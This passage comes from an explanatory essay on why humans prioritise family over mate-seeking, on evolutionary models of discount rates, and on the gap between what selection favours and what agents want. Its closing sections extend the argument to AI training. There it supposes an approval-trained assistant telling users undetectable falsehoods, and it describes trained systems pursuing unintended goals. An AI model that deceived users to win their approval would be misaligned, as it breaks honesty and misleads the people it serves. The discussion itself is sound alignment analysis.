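People mostly don't put sex and courtship near the top of their priorities, though we might expect them to if reproduction is as important as this account suggests. *Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 3,214 adults ranked ten goals by their importance in their current lives. They overwhelmingly put finding a new partner at the bottom, while staying with a partner and caring for children or other relatives stood out at the top. However, the participants were interested in life coaching, their average age was 47, and more than two thirds of them were women with a committed relationship or children, so they might well have had little interest in finding a new partner.

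Ko and colleagues therefore looked at broader samples, who had filled in a questionnaire on how far they agreed with statements about their motives, such as "Caring for family members is important to me" and "I am interested in finding a new romantic/sexual partner". The table gives the gap between the averages for family care and mate-seeking as *d*, which is measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 large. The figures include the corrections from the 2021 *Corrigendum*, which fixed coding errors in the data from Spain without changing the conclusions.

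| Group | People | How far family care exceeds mate-seeking (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults recruited online | 1,560 | 1.78 |
| People in 27 countries | 7,296 | 1.62 |
| American undergraduates | 497 | 1.52 |
| People without a long-term partner, pooled from several samples | 5,177 | 1.03 |

The two motives ranked in the same order in each of the 27 countries. As earlier research would suggest, men scored higher than women on mate-seeking and women scored higher on family care. Across the 27 countries, these differences were 0.24 and 0.32, which are small compared with the gap between the two motives.

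Mate-seeking differed much more by relationship status than by sex, with single people scoring well above people in relationships (*d* = 1.21). The motive looks a little like hunger, which fades after an animal eats, whereas caring for relatives has no obvious end point. But these scores compare different people at one time, so they don't show how the motive changes when someone finds a partner.

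The largest survey of these motives, *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022), covers 15,915 people in 42 countries. The first wave ran from 2016 to 2019 and the second from April to November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pick and colleagues present the survey as a resource for comparing societies and periods. Nineteen countries took part in both waves, so researchers can study, for example, whether people cared more about avoiding disease once the pandemic had begun. But different people took part in each wave, and the second group was about four years older on average, so a difference between the waves might not be an effect of the pandemic. The survey also seems to overlap with the data from 27 countries, which came from a collection that many of the same researchers were still running in 2019. Agreement between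 the two would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams.

Self-reports like these are evidence of people's priorities. Participants answered anonymously, the ranking and the questionnaire gave the same general picture, and single people reported more interest in finding a partner, as they should if the answers are honest. But most people know that they are supposed to care about their families, and a married person who ranked "finding a new romantic/sexual partner" highly would in effect be admitting to thoughts of an affair. Ko and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that people chose answers that sound respectable. The wording is also uneven, because the family statement above is about what is important to someone, while the partner statement is about what the person is interested in now.

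Answers also depend on what people think the question is about. When Krems and her colleagues asked participants what they would be doing if they were pursuing meaning in life, the answers reflected family care much more than mate-seeking. When they asked about maximising pleasure, the answers reflected both about equally.

People's sincere statements of their priorities are a poor guide to how they will spend a particular evening. A student may care more about a younger sister than about dating and still go on a date, because the sister doesn't need anything that night. Surveys measure how important people consider their motives, but provide little information about what happens when something activates one of them.

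### Can a picture activate a mating motive?

Experimenters can switch on much of a mouse's hunger with light, but psychologists who want to activate a mating motive in people have had to use gentler methods. The main one is priming, which means exposing people to something that may bring the motive to mind and then measuring a seemingly unrelated choice. In an experiment described in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2019), participants rated photographs of people of the opposite sex and wrote about a perfect date with one of them. A control group rated other pictures, such as streets. The men who had imagined a date then reported more willingness to take risks than the men in the control group, but the women showed no such effect.

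Most of these experiments drew on costly signalling theory, which holds that an expensive or dangerous display can convincingly advertise wealth or strength because a poorer or weaker rival couldn't manage it. If men evolved to advertise themselves this way, thinking about women should make them more willing to show off. Researchers reported that such primes made men more willing to buy conspicuous luxuries and take risks, and reduced their loss aversion, which is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Another team reported that sexual images made participants less patient. Their average rating of how happy they were about a delayed payment fell from 102 to 85 millimetres along a scale, while the control group's hardly changed.

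Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues (2015), in *Romance, risk, and replication*, examined 15 of these studies together and found strong signs of publication bias, p-hacking or both. Publication bias arises when failed experiments go unpublished. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The researchers then ran eight studies of their own with more than 1,600 participants, and none reproduced the effects. In one, they registered the methods in advance and recruited 650 people to repeat an experiment on loss aversion by a team that included Kenrick. The 222 people who got the romantic prime were no less loss averse than the 222 in the control group. This held for men and women of all ages.

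Sundie, Beal, Neuberg and Kenrick defended the original findings. According to Shanks and Vadillo, they argued that mating primes are sensitive to context and that the replications had changed the context by including people up to the age of 60 and people who weren't heterosexual. They also thought the romantic prime in the replications was weak, and they objected to the choice of results for the meta-analysis. They offered their own p-curve analysis, which shows how the significant p-values in a set of studies are distributed. Real effects tend to produce many very small values, whereas p-hacking tends to produce values just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Sundie and colleagues took their curve as evidence that the effect was real.

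Some of these objections can be checked against the data, which give them little support. Shanks and Vadillo report that in two of the replications only 12 of 235 participants identified as homosexual, and fewer than a tenth were older than 35. Leaving out either group didn't change the results. Seven of the 15 original studies also didn't mention screening people for sexual orientation. Part of the evidence for sensitivity to context was that primes affect men and women differently. This finding was among those that had failed to replicate, so relying on it was circular. Shanks and Vadillo also reanalysed the p-curve and concluded that it pointed to p-hacking.

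Another of their arguments is less persuasive. They point out that when many laboratories tested similar kinds of priming, such as reminders of money, the results varied little between laboratories. They think this makes it unlikely that a hidden difference in context caused the replications of romantic priming to fail. But several of those other effects are also in doubt, and an effect that doesn't exist will be absent in every laboratory, so these uniform results don't show how much a real effect would vary.

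On balance, there is little reason to believe that seeing a few photographs makes men spend or gamble differently. Kenrick and colleagues cited experiments of this type, so their claims about immediate triggers now have less support, but this doesn't affect their account of the order in which motives develop. A real mating opportunity might still change men's decisions. The photographs didn't offer one, and male mice, as we saw, ate less when a female was in the cage. The meta-analysis covered only decisions, so it didn't assess claims that mating primes make people more creative or more aggressive.

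### Reminders of death

In a related 2011 experiment, Griskevicius and colleagues gave American students a fake newspaper article about rising violence and then offered them choices about money. Students who had grown up relatively rich became more cautious and patient, while those who had grown up relatively poor took more risks and preferred quicker payments. The proposed explanation was that early hardship teaches people to take what they can while they can. This is part of the wider question of whether evolution tuned our discount rates to the risk of death.

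Pepper and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, tried three times to repeat one of these experiments in Britain. The original had 71 participants, and the British attempts had 72 students and then online samples of 159 and 162 people. The volunteers chose between a 50% chance of £800 and a smaller sum for certain, and between £100 tomorrow and a larger sum in 90 days. The effect of the article did not depend significantly on childhood wealth in any of the three attempts, or when the results were combined.

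The British article described stabbings instead of the shootings in the American one, and in a pilot test it left readers with less of a sense that the future was uncertain, which might have weakened the effect. In the third attempt, however, even people who felt more endangered after reading the article didn't show the original pattern. With fewer than 400 participants in total, a small effect could still have gone unnoticed. When Pepper and colleagues pooled the three samples, they found that the article made men more patient and women less patient, but they hadn't set out to test this, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

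These failures show that a brief reminder of danger or mating doesn't reliably change how someone handles money. People may still take both into account when they make plans. Reproduction influences planning more obviously through the timetable it imposes.

### Planning around fertility and childhood

Women can have children for up to about three decades, and men potentially for longer. Children depend on adults for many years. Schaller and colleagues note that human babies are exceptionally immature at birth, and that people devote a larger part of their adult lives to raising offspring than other primates do. Someone who wants children therefore has to begin a long commitment within a limited time.

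Suppose a woman of 24 wants two children three years apart, with the second by 37 to leave some margin. She has to have the first by 34. If she wants three years of secure work and saving before that, she has to finish her training by 31, and if she wants to be a doctor and the training takes seven years, she has to start now. She may not want a baby yet, but her wish to have one later already determines what she does this autumn. If she wanted no children, or could have them at any age, she could travel for two years first and move everything else back.

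| Her age | What has to happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Training starts | Seven years of study |
| 31 | Secure work and saving start | Three years of preparation |
| 34 | First child | A three-year gap between children |
| 37 | Second child | The limit she has set |
| 55 | Second child turns 18 | The length of childhood |

The long dependence of children also affects saving. She will have at least one child under 18 from the age of 34 until she is 55. If she retires at 67, that leaves only twelve years to save without a child to support, so she may want to start saving before the first is born. Saving that early competes with paying for her training, but the training takes priority because it raises her income in every later year.

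A man with the same wishes may have a later biological limit, but if he plans to have children with a partner his own age, her limit applies to his plans too. He has more time only if he is willing to look for a younger partner later. How much these limits matter therefore depends on what both partners want.

Employers can make the timetable easier or harder to follow. Many people are building a career during the years in which they can have children, and a career brings both security and esteem. Kenrick suggested to Pacific Standard that employers could reduce the conflict by letting people work from home or take their children to school. In the example, if the training course allowed a break for a baby, the woman would not need to finish it by 31. She could then take her two years abroad, even though her motives would be the same.

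The ages in this example are invented, and it shows only what would be sensible for someone with these wishes. Many people become parents or end up childless without any such calculation. Researchers can test how far people plan this way by studying cases where the deadline changes but the wish for children doesn't, for instance when a medical test shows that someone has fewer fertile years than they had assumed. If the timetable matters, such people should have children sooner and postpone or shorten whatever they had meant to do first.

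Parents also have to keep to the plan through long stretches they don't enjoy. Ko and colleagues cite research in which parents got relatively little pleasure from moment to moment with their children, but reported more happiness and meaning in their lives overall. Schaller and colleagues see no paradox in this, because people often do things they don't much enjoy to get something they want, as when they peel potatoes for dinner. An observer who judged parents' motives only by what they enjoyed in the moment would wrongly expect them to give up soon.

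## How reproduction and death set a planning horizon

Parents make plans that run for decades, but few people would give up much today for a benefit in five hundred years, partly because people value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. Biologists and economists have tried to work out from facts about births and deaths how quickly natural selection should make that value fall. Their derivations also help us think about artificial agents, because they show which features of human life could have made us impatient.

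### Three for one in fifty years

Suppose someone can pay 1 now to receive 3 in fifty years, in units that allow for inflation. With a constant discount rate *r*, a payoff *B* that arrives after *t* years has a present value of

*B* · e^(−*rt*)

At 1% a year, the present value of the return of 3 is 3 · e^(−0.5), or about 1.82. That is more than the cost, so the investment is worth making. At 2.3%, the present value is 3 · e^(−1.15), or about 0.95, which is less than the cost, so the person should keep the money. The break-even rate is about 2.2%.

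| Discount rate per year | Time for a payoff to lose half its value | Present value of 3 in fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 3.00 |
| 1% | 69 years | 1.82 |
| 2.3% | 30 years | 0.95 |
| 5.5% | 13 years | 0.19 |
| 12% | 6 years | 0.007 |

With this kind of planning horizon, the weight given to the future declines gradually. Someone with a discount rate of 12% still gives the distant future some weight, but so little that it will hardly ever change a decision.

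### Growth and mortality

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, explain the simplest evolutionary argument with an animal that can breed at the age of one and, if it survives, again at two. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the number of offspring it has at each age, *p* its chance of surviving from one to two, and λ the factor by which its line of descendants grows each year. All newborns reach the age of one. In the long run, λ satisfies

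1 = *x*₁/λ + *p* · *x*₂/λ²

Selection favours whatever makes λ largest. An animal that has one fewer offspring at age one therefore needs λ/*p* extra offspring at age two to make up for it. Turning that ratio into a yearly rate gives ln λ − ln *p*, the rate of population growth plus the rate of mortality.

An offspring now is worth more than one next year partly because the animal may die before it can breed again. In a growing population, an offspring born this year also has a head start because it can have offspring of its own by next year. If the population grows by 2% a year and 4% of the animals die each year, one offspring now is worth 1.02/0.96, or about 1.06, offspring next year, which is a discount rate of about 6%.

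Differences between species seem to fit this account. Robson and colleagues note that predators usually kill a smaller share of birds than of ground-dwelling mammals of the same size. Birds also put more into maintaining their bodies, and their fathers more often help raise the young.

Foragers could neither borrow nor store much food, but raising children may explain why they evolved a discount rate. Robson and Robalino (2025) point out in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that foragers make a very large investment in their children. Adults feed them for many years while they learn to hunt and gather, and the return comes when the children become productive themselves.

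For humans, the sum of growth and mortality is small. The population hardly grew, on average, over roughly two million years of human evolution. In a 2008 working paper, Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that yearly mortality among our ancestors ran from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds. Evolved discount rates should then be between about 1% and 4%, but they also cite measured rates as high as 12% to 20%. To a 25-year-old who applied a 12% rate to everything, a pound received at age 65 would be worth less than a penny today.

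### A child carries half a parent's genes

In 1994 Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, proposed another source of impatience, which is that children are not genetic copies of their parents. Imagine a mother who can use some resource now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds on reaching the age her mother is today. Rogers compares the two in four steps:

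1. The mother now and the daughter later are the same age, so they can expect the same number of future children. Their prospects cancel out of the comparison.
2. A rare gene that leads the mother to invest has a one-half chance of being in the daughter. A benefit to the daughter therefore counts half as much for the spread of that gene.
3. If the population grows at a yearly rate *g*, a benefit that arrives one generation, or *T* years, later also shrinks by a factor of e^(−*gT*), because each individual is then a smaller share of the whole.
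4. An investment that earns interest at a rate *i* grows by e^(*iT*) over the same period. Selection favours neither more nor less investment when these effects balance:

½ · e^(−*gT*) · e^(*iT*) = 1, so *i* = (ln 2)/*T* + *g*

With a stable population, *g* is zero and the rate is ln 2 per generation. Mothers in Taiwan in 1906 were 28.9 years old on average when their daughters were born, which gives a rate of 2.4% a year. A generation of thirty years gives the 2.3% used above. At that rate, three units in fifty years are worth slightly less than one unit now. Rogers also expected the real interest rate to settle near this figure, and thought it roughly did.

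In a more complex version, the future benefit goes to whichever family member it would help most, including the investor. Rogers used birth records from nineteenth-century Utah and found that people of every age should discount delays of more than fifty years at roughly 2% a year. Changing life expectancy from about 20 to about 80 made little difference, because a stable population with more deaths must also have more births, and the two effects nearly cancel.

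Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept the basic approach but argue that the 2% figure does not follow. Rogers's equation holds only if the mother does best by keeping some of her resources and investing the rest for when her daughter reaches the mother's current age. But a mother of 20 could invest for her newborn daughter to benefit at 20, and a mother of 30 could invest for hers to benefit at 30. Halving the value over 20 years implies a rate of 3.5%, while halving it over 30 implies 2.3%. A single interest rate can't match both, so the best amount for most of these investments will be nothing, and those investments can't be used to work out the exact rate.

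Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers's measure of a future child's value treats all children alike, although a child who receives more from its mother is more likely to survive. In their example, parents who followed Rogers's measure would save too little. Rogers's simple derivation also leaves out the chance that the daughter dies before the benefit arrives.

The one-half still matters in their example, but the resulting rate depends on how much extra resources improve survival at different ages. In the later model by Robson and colleagues, sexual reproduction can even make adults more patient. Parents give less to each child, because it carries only half their genes, and use more to keep themselves alive. This makes them more likely to survive, so they have less reason to discount the future. Rogers's argument therefore gives the right answer for one special kind of gift, but it doesn't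 establish a general human discount rate.

### Dangers that strike everyone at once

Droughts and epidemics may explain more of the gap. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that when each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favours a discount rate equal to the population growth rate plus the mortality rate. When a danger strikes many individuals together, selection can favour a higher rate.

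A disaster that had a 1% chance of happening each year and killed 97% of people of all ages would add only about one percentage point to a person's yearly risk of death. But the survivors would have to multiply 33-fold to restore the population. The disaster would reduce the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points, since ln 0.03 is about −3.5 and the disaster would strike on average once in a hundred years.

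The disaster doesn't favour having children later, however, because it threatens a child born now as much as a parent who waits. When a danger is equal at all ages, it doesn't affect the choice between early and late births, and the discount rate equals the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died.

Robson and Robalino estimate that rate from data on the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay. If women had an average of 0.15 daughters a year between ages 15 and 45, and nobody died before 45, the population would grow by 5.5% a year. Over the long run, deaths must have cancelled this growth, and ordinary deaths of 2% a year together with the imagined disaster would be enough to do so. Adding zero growth to average mortality of about 3% would then suggest a discount rate of 3%, but selection would favour 5.5%.

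This shows that the mechanism could be important, but showing that it was important is much harder. The disaster would have to happen about once a century. To show that such events are possible, Robson and Robalino cite a genetic study suggesting that our ancestors' population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago and stayed there for around 100,000 years. One long collapse is weak evidence of how often short ones happened. Their milder version, in which half the population dies in one year out of twenty, is just as hard to check.

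Whether 5.5% is high enough depends on which measurements we trust. Robson and Robalino think a rate of about 5% covers most estimates made outside the laboratory. Experiments often give higher rates, and they suggest that some of these may reflect difficulty in thinking about the choices rather than impatience. Participants may also doubt that the experimenter will really pay them in three months. (The failed attempts to change people's patience with news stories about violence don't count for or against these models, which concern preferences formed over many generations.)

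### How impatience should change with age

The rate of population growth is the same for everyone, but fertility and the risk of death change over a lifetime. Chu, Chien and Lee, among others, conclude that evolved discount rates should therefore vary with age, though the predicted pattern differs between models.

Rogers predicts that young adults should be the most impatient. In the calculation based on Utah, a woman of 20 discounts a benefit that arrives within five years at 5.9% a year. Over twenty years her average rate is 3.2%, so help at 40 is worth about half as much to her as help now, mainly because she can expect fewer further children by then. Kageyama (2009), in *On the intertemporal allocation of consumption, mortality and life-history strategies*, concludes nearly the opposite, that impatience is lowest at around 20 and rises afterwards. In their working paper, Robson and Samuelson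 expect high discount rates among young children and old people because both are more likely to die, although the chance to help younger relatives might make the old more patient.

Lu, Lu and Lu (2022), in *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, found a U-shaped relationship between age and discounting among 242 Chinese participants. This looks more like the pattern of mortality than like Rogers's prediction. An evolved discount rate could explain greater impatience in old age, but so could a psychological theory described in *Aging and Economic Preferences*, on which people turn towards present goals as they come to see their remaining time as short.

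A discount rate that changes with age need not make people change their minds. In Rogers's model, the discount applied to a given year depends almost entirely on how old the person will be in that year, and hardly at all on how far away it is. Someone who at 20 prefers a benefit at 50 to a smaller one at 45 will therefore still prefer it at 44. The model may help to explain why a young adult saves little, but it can't explain Rogers's example of someone who plans on Monday to diet on Tuesday and then gives in to a chocolate cake.

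Other evolutionary models try to explain such reversals by the risk that a reward will disappear, as when a rival takes food before an animal can return for it. Robson and Samuelson prefer to keep this risk separate from time preference. An animal that eats at once because a rival might take the food may care just as much about tomorrow's meal as today's.

### Agents that do not age, breed or die

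An artificial agent might have no fixed lifespan and no offspring. If we put zero growth and zero mortality into the evolutionary formula, the discount rate is zero, and a payoff of 3 in fifty years is still worth 3. Such an agent might still be impatient, because the formula describes what selection would favour. A designer could give the agent any discount rate, and training might produce one that nobody chose.

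Even an agent that cares equally about all times may act as if it were impatient, because it may not expect to be there to secure a later outcome. Let *d* be the yearly rate at which the agent values outcomes less because they are later, and *h* the yearly risk of its permanent loss. If the payoff depends on the agent's survival, its present value is

*B* · e^(−*dt*) · e^(−*ht*) = *B* · e^(−(*d* + *h*)*t*)

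Only the sum of the two rates affects this choice. An agent with *d* = 2.3% and no risk of loss will turn down the fifty-year investment, as will one with *d* = 0 and a 2.3% risk. An observer can't tell them apart until something changes the risk. The table compares them with an agent whose task ends in ten years and whose goal includes nothing after that.

| Agent | Present value at first | If a backup cuts any risk of loss to 1% a year | If someone reliable will secure the payoff anyway |
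|---|---|---|---|
| Values later outcomes 2.3% less each year; no risk of loss | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Values all times equally; 2.3% yearly risk of loss | 0.95 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Task ends in ten years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A backup makes an agent more patient only if the risk of loss was what made it impatient, and it helps less if the same event could destroy both copies. A machine with a 10% chance of failing for good each year has about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty years. With a second machine that fails independently, and prompt replacement whenever one fails, the agent has a 1% chance of losing both in the same year and a 60% chance of lasting fifty years. The investment is then worth about 1.8, but only about 0.66 if there is also a 2% chance each year that the operator closes down and deletes everything. Adding more machines would not remove that risk.

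Whether a copy's success satisfies an agent's goal depends on whether the agent cares who gets the result. If the agent's final goal is for someone to prove a theorem, a copy with the same goal can do the work in its place. But if the agent wants to be the one who proves it, the copy's success may be worth nothing to the agent. Human parents are somewhere in between, since they usually care about their children's success but also about their own.

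Copying also changes the evolutionary argument. Rogers notes that the ln 2 term disappears when offspring are genetically identical to their parents, which leaves only the term for population growth. So if programs copied themselves exactly and passed on their discount rates, a child's half share of genes would no longer be a reason for impatience. But if programs that copied themselves sooner came to outnumber the rest, growth would favour impatience again. A population that doubled every month would favour a discount rate of ln 2 per month, and a payoff a year away would then count for about 1/4,000 as much as the same payoff now. This applies only to programs that multiply and compete, not to a single agent with a backup.

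Unlike a discount rate, a fixed deadline makes an agent less patient as it approaches, even if the agent values later work exactly as much as earlier work. Suppose an agent has to process as many records as it can by Friday evening and could first spend two days writing a tool that doubles its speed. With ten days left, the tool is worth writing, because eight days at double speed do as much as sixteen ordinary days. With three days left it isn't, because the one remaining fast day would do only as much as two ordinary days. An agent that counts only the present month would also become less patient as the month runs out.

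The agent's plans also depend on whether Friday is the deadline in its goal or only the day it expects its operator to switch it off. If the goal covers only records processed by Friday, the agent has no reason to care what happens on Saturday. If the goal is to get the records processed, however long that takes, the agent has a reason to spend its last hours before the shutdown writing instructions for whoever takes over.

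A patient agent may still prefer to have resources early, because it can invest them. At 3% a year, 1 unit grows to about 4.4 in fifty years, so the agent should refuse to give up 1 unit now for 3 units then. Patience can also keep an agent from ever getting what it wants. Suppose its resources grow at 3% a year until it spends them, and it gets what it wants only by spending them. If it doesn't discount the future, faces no risk and has no deadline, waiting another year is always better than spending now, so there is no best time to spend. A deadline or a discount rate above 3% would give it a reason to stop waiting.

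## What an agent was selected for and what it wants

Rogers's equation gives the discount rate that natural selection would favour, but a mother who saves for her daughter does so because she wants her daughter to have a good life, not to spread a gene for saving. Selection preserved traits that led to more descendants, yet hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. People want food, company, children, respect and much else.

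### Criterion and motive

A selection criterion is the measure that determines which variants a process keeps. In natural selection, that measure is fitness, which includes copies of a gene that relatives pass on. A motive belongs to the resulting agent. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature, such as the eye, that spread because it helped with survival or reproduction.

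Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with a woman called Susan, who is salting her eggs. Someone who regards people as fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt helps her reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how well that mechanism matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when much of human evolution took place. Selection acted on her ancestors, so it can't adjust what she does now.

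They also think that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This seems too strong as a claim about what someone can aim at, because a person could decide to have as many descendants as possible. But the goal gives little day-to-day guidance. Salt tastes good as soon as someone eats it, but nobody can count their descendants until long after the choices that produced them.

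Behaviour can still serve fitness very well. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that it does so to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to the adaptation. They accept that treating animals as fitness-maximizers can be a useful shortcut. This shortcut is a predictive reading of motive, in the sense used earlier, and it becomes unreliable when conditions change.

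The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the distinction to sweet food in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). People like sugar because, over thousands of generations, those who liked it ate better and had more children. The same taste may now lead someone to eat so much chocolate that they have fewer. Yudkowsky adds that nobody who was deliberately maximizing fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is an exaggeration, since one cookie does little harm and sharing it might win a friend, but a daily tub of ice cream would be hard to justify as a way to maximize fitness.

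### Contraception and falling birth rates

Before reliable contraception, someone who wanted sex and someone who wanted descendants would often have done the same thing. Contraception makes it possible to tell them apart, because only the person who wants sex has a reason to use it. Its popularity is therefore good evidence that the desire for sex is not a desire for descendants.

Birth rates support the same conclusion. *A lot of people want kids* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, and from roughly three or four to two or fewer in the most industrialised regions. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without immigration. At 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and after five generations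 the population would be less than a fifth of its original size.

A low birth rate doesn't by itself prove that parents don't want as many descendants as possible. Parents who did might have two children instead of six if the two, with better schooling and more money, would go on to have larger families. But this can't explain birth rates that stay below replacement from one generation to the next, because the children aren't having those larger families.

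Sperm banks provide a cleaner test, because other people raise the children and the donor gives up almost nothing. A man whose final goal was to have descendants should be willing to pay to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the banks pay the donors instead, and that most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children.

Many people want children, and the adults in Ko's surveys ranked caring for their families among their top priorities. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this is not a wish to pass on genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaving the child's personality unchanged and protecting them from every disease. They expect that most parents would eventually welcome it, even though the child would no longer carry their genes. That is a guess about an imaginary case, but adoptive parents already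 devote decades to children with whom they may share no recent ancestors.

Some writers reply that human motives still serve fitness fairly well. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success as measured by fitness, since humans did not become so clever that they stopped reproducing and died out. In a discussion of *The evolution argument sucks*, one contributor observes that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so whether this counts as success is a matter of interpretation.

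These replies are about results, but the question is what people aim at. Our motives worked well for most of human history, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect. Population size is also a poor measure of what selection favours. Selection acts on differences between variants within a population, so growth that multiplies every variant equally favours none of them.

Nate Soares concedes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that no small change to a person's psychology would dramatically increase their fitness, because evolution would probably have made it already. That may have been true of our ancestors, but it is doubtful now. A strong urge to donate sperm could give a man dozens of extra children, and sperm banks are too recent for selection to have produced such an urge.

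Selection might eventually adapt people to contraception. If the wish for children is partly inherited, people who have it strongly will leave more descendants in a world with contraception, and the wish will become more common. This would take many generations, and it would make people want children more, which is still different from wanting fitness.

### Why separate motives can beat a wish for fitness

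In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that evolution could in theory have given people one overriding drive for descendants, so that they sought hot meals only as a means to that end. Instead, people have a separate desire for hot meals. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that the single drive would be better for an agent that fully understood how the world works, but that an agent without that understanding can do better by wanting food and sex directly.

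Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this idea with simulated agents. They kept two numbers apart. Fitness, *F*, scores an agent's whole life, and the agent never receives it. Reward, *r*, is what the agent learns from while it is alive. The best reward function is the one whose agents have the highest fitness on average across many environments:

*r*\* = the *r* that maximizes the average of *F*(life of an agent that learns from *r*)

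In the hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ between environments, so each agent has to find them. Eating removes hunger for one time step. Drinking removes thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

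Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward for every combination of hunger and thirst. Agents lived for 75,000 steps. The most successful function was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most, because the agents were hungry nearly all the time. In that row, the reward per step is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty than when it isn't, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04, and when the penalty was too large, the agents didn't eat often enough.

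An agent rewarded only for relieving hunger can learn that water is useful, but it has to connect drinking with a meal that comes several moves later, in a corner it may not have found yet. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately. Singh and colleagues explain that rewarding fitness alone would also lead an agent to the best behaviour in a stable environment if it had unlimited time and a suitable learning method, but real lives are too short for that.

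These agents are simple enough that we can treat reward as their goal, which isn't a safe assumption for larger systems. Drinking is an instrumental goal for an agent rewarded only for eating, while for the more successful agent, avoiding thirst is also a final goal. If someone took away the food, only the more successful agent would still have a reason to stay near the water and drink, even though drinking could no longer add to its fitness.

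In another experiment, agents could get food only by opening a box and eating the prey inside at once, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself, so agents spent that half running between the boxes and opening them, which would have looked like play to an observer. When food appeared, they could collect it immediately, while agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn how.

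The largest difference came from an experiment in the 2010 paper, in which a simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that was visible only when the bird reached it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, over 200 simulated environments.

| What the bird was rewarded for | Worms eaten |
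|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly doing things it hadn't done recently, with a smaller reward for eating | 408.7 |

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that well-designed internal rewards can help an agent achieve its designer's goals. In one of their experiments, a simulated bird that wanted only worms did worse than one that wanted nothing. The bird that wanted worms planned as if they would reappear where it had found one before, so it tended to get stuck in the one place where the next worm could not be. Adding a liking for novelty made up for this flaw in its reasoning.

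The researchers built these environments to illustrate the point, and they searched lists of reward functions instead of simulating evolution. The lists included fitness-based rewards, so the best function could not do worse than those. The experiments therefore show that a limited agent can do much better with motives separate from fitness, but they don't show how often this happens in nature.

Greater intelligence doesn't close the gap between what an agent was selected for and what it wants. An agent that understood its world perfectly would no longer need a liking for novelty, but it wouldn't lose the liking just for that reason, much as people who learn why humans evolved a taste for sugar still enjoy cake.

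### From evolution to the training of AI

Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. The method scores a neural network's output, calculates how a small change to each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would affect the score, and nudges all of them in the direction that improves it. Yudkowsky, Soares and others argue that this could produce the same kind of gap that evolution did. The argument has five steps:

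1. The process favours systems according to what they do. It doesn't inspect their motives.
2. Several different motives can lead to the same behaviour in the conditions of training.
3. The score therefore doesn't settle which of those motives the system ends up with. That also depends on which are easiest for the process to produce.
4. In new conditions, motives that used to agree can favour different actions.
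5. A trained system may therefore pursue something its developers didn't intend, and do so competently.

Suppose developers train an assistant by rewarding answers that users approve of. The assistant might end up trying to help users or trying to win their approval. As long as users can check the answers, it has reason to tell the truth either way. But when a user would be happier with a falsehood that nobody will discover, only an assistant seeking approval has reason to tell it.

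The first step holds for ordinary training, although developers could in principle score a network's internal activity as well. It is also the starting point of the behavioral selection model, a later account of where AI motives come from. The second step is hard to deny, because many motives can produce the same behaviour. The conclusion, however, is only that a gap may appear. Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that humans don't maximize fitness. He accepts that there is more room to argue about his separate claim that the future would be bad if AI systems cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness.

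### Does the comparison with evolution hold?

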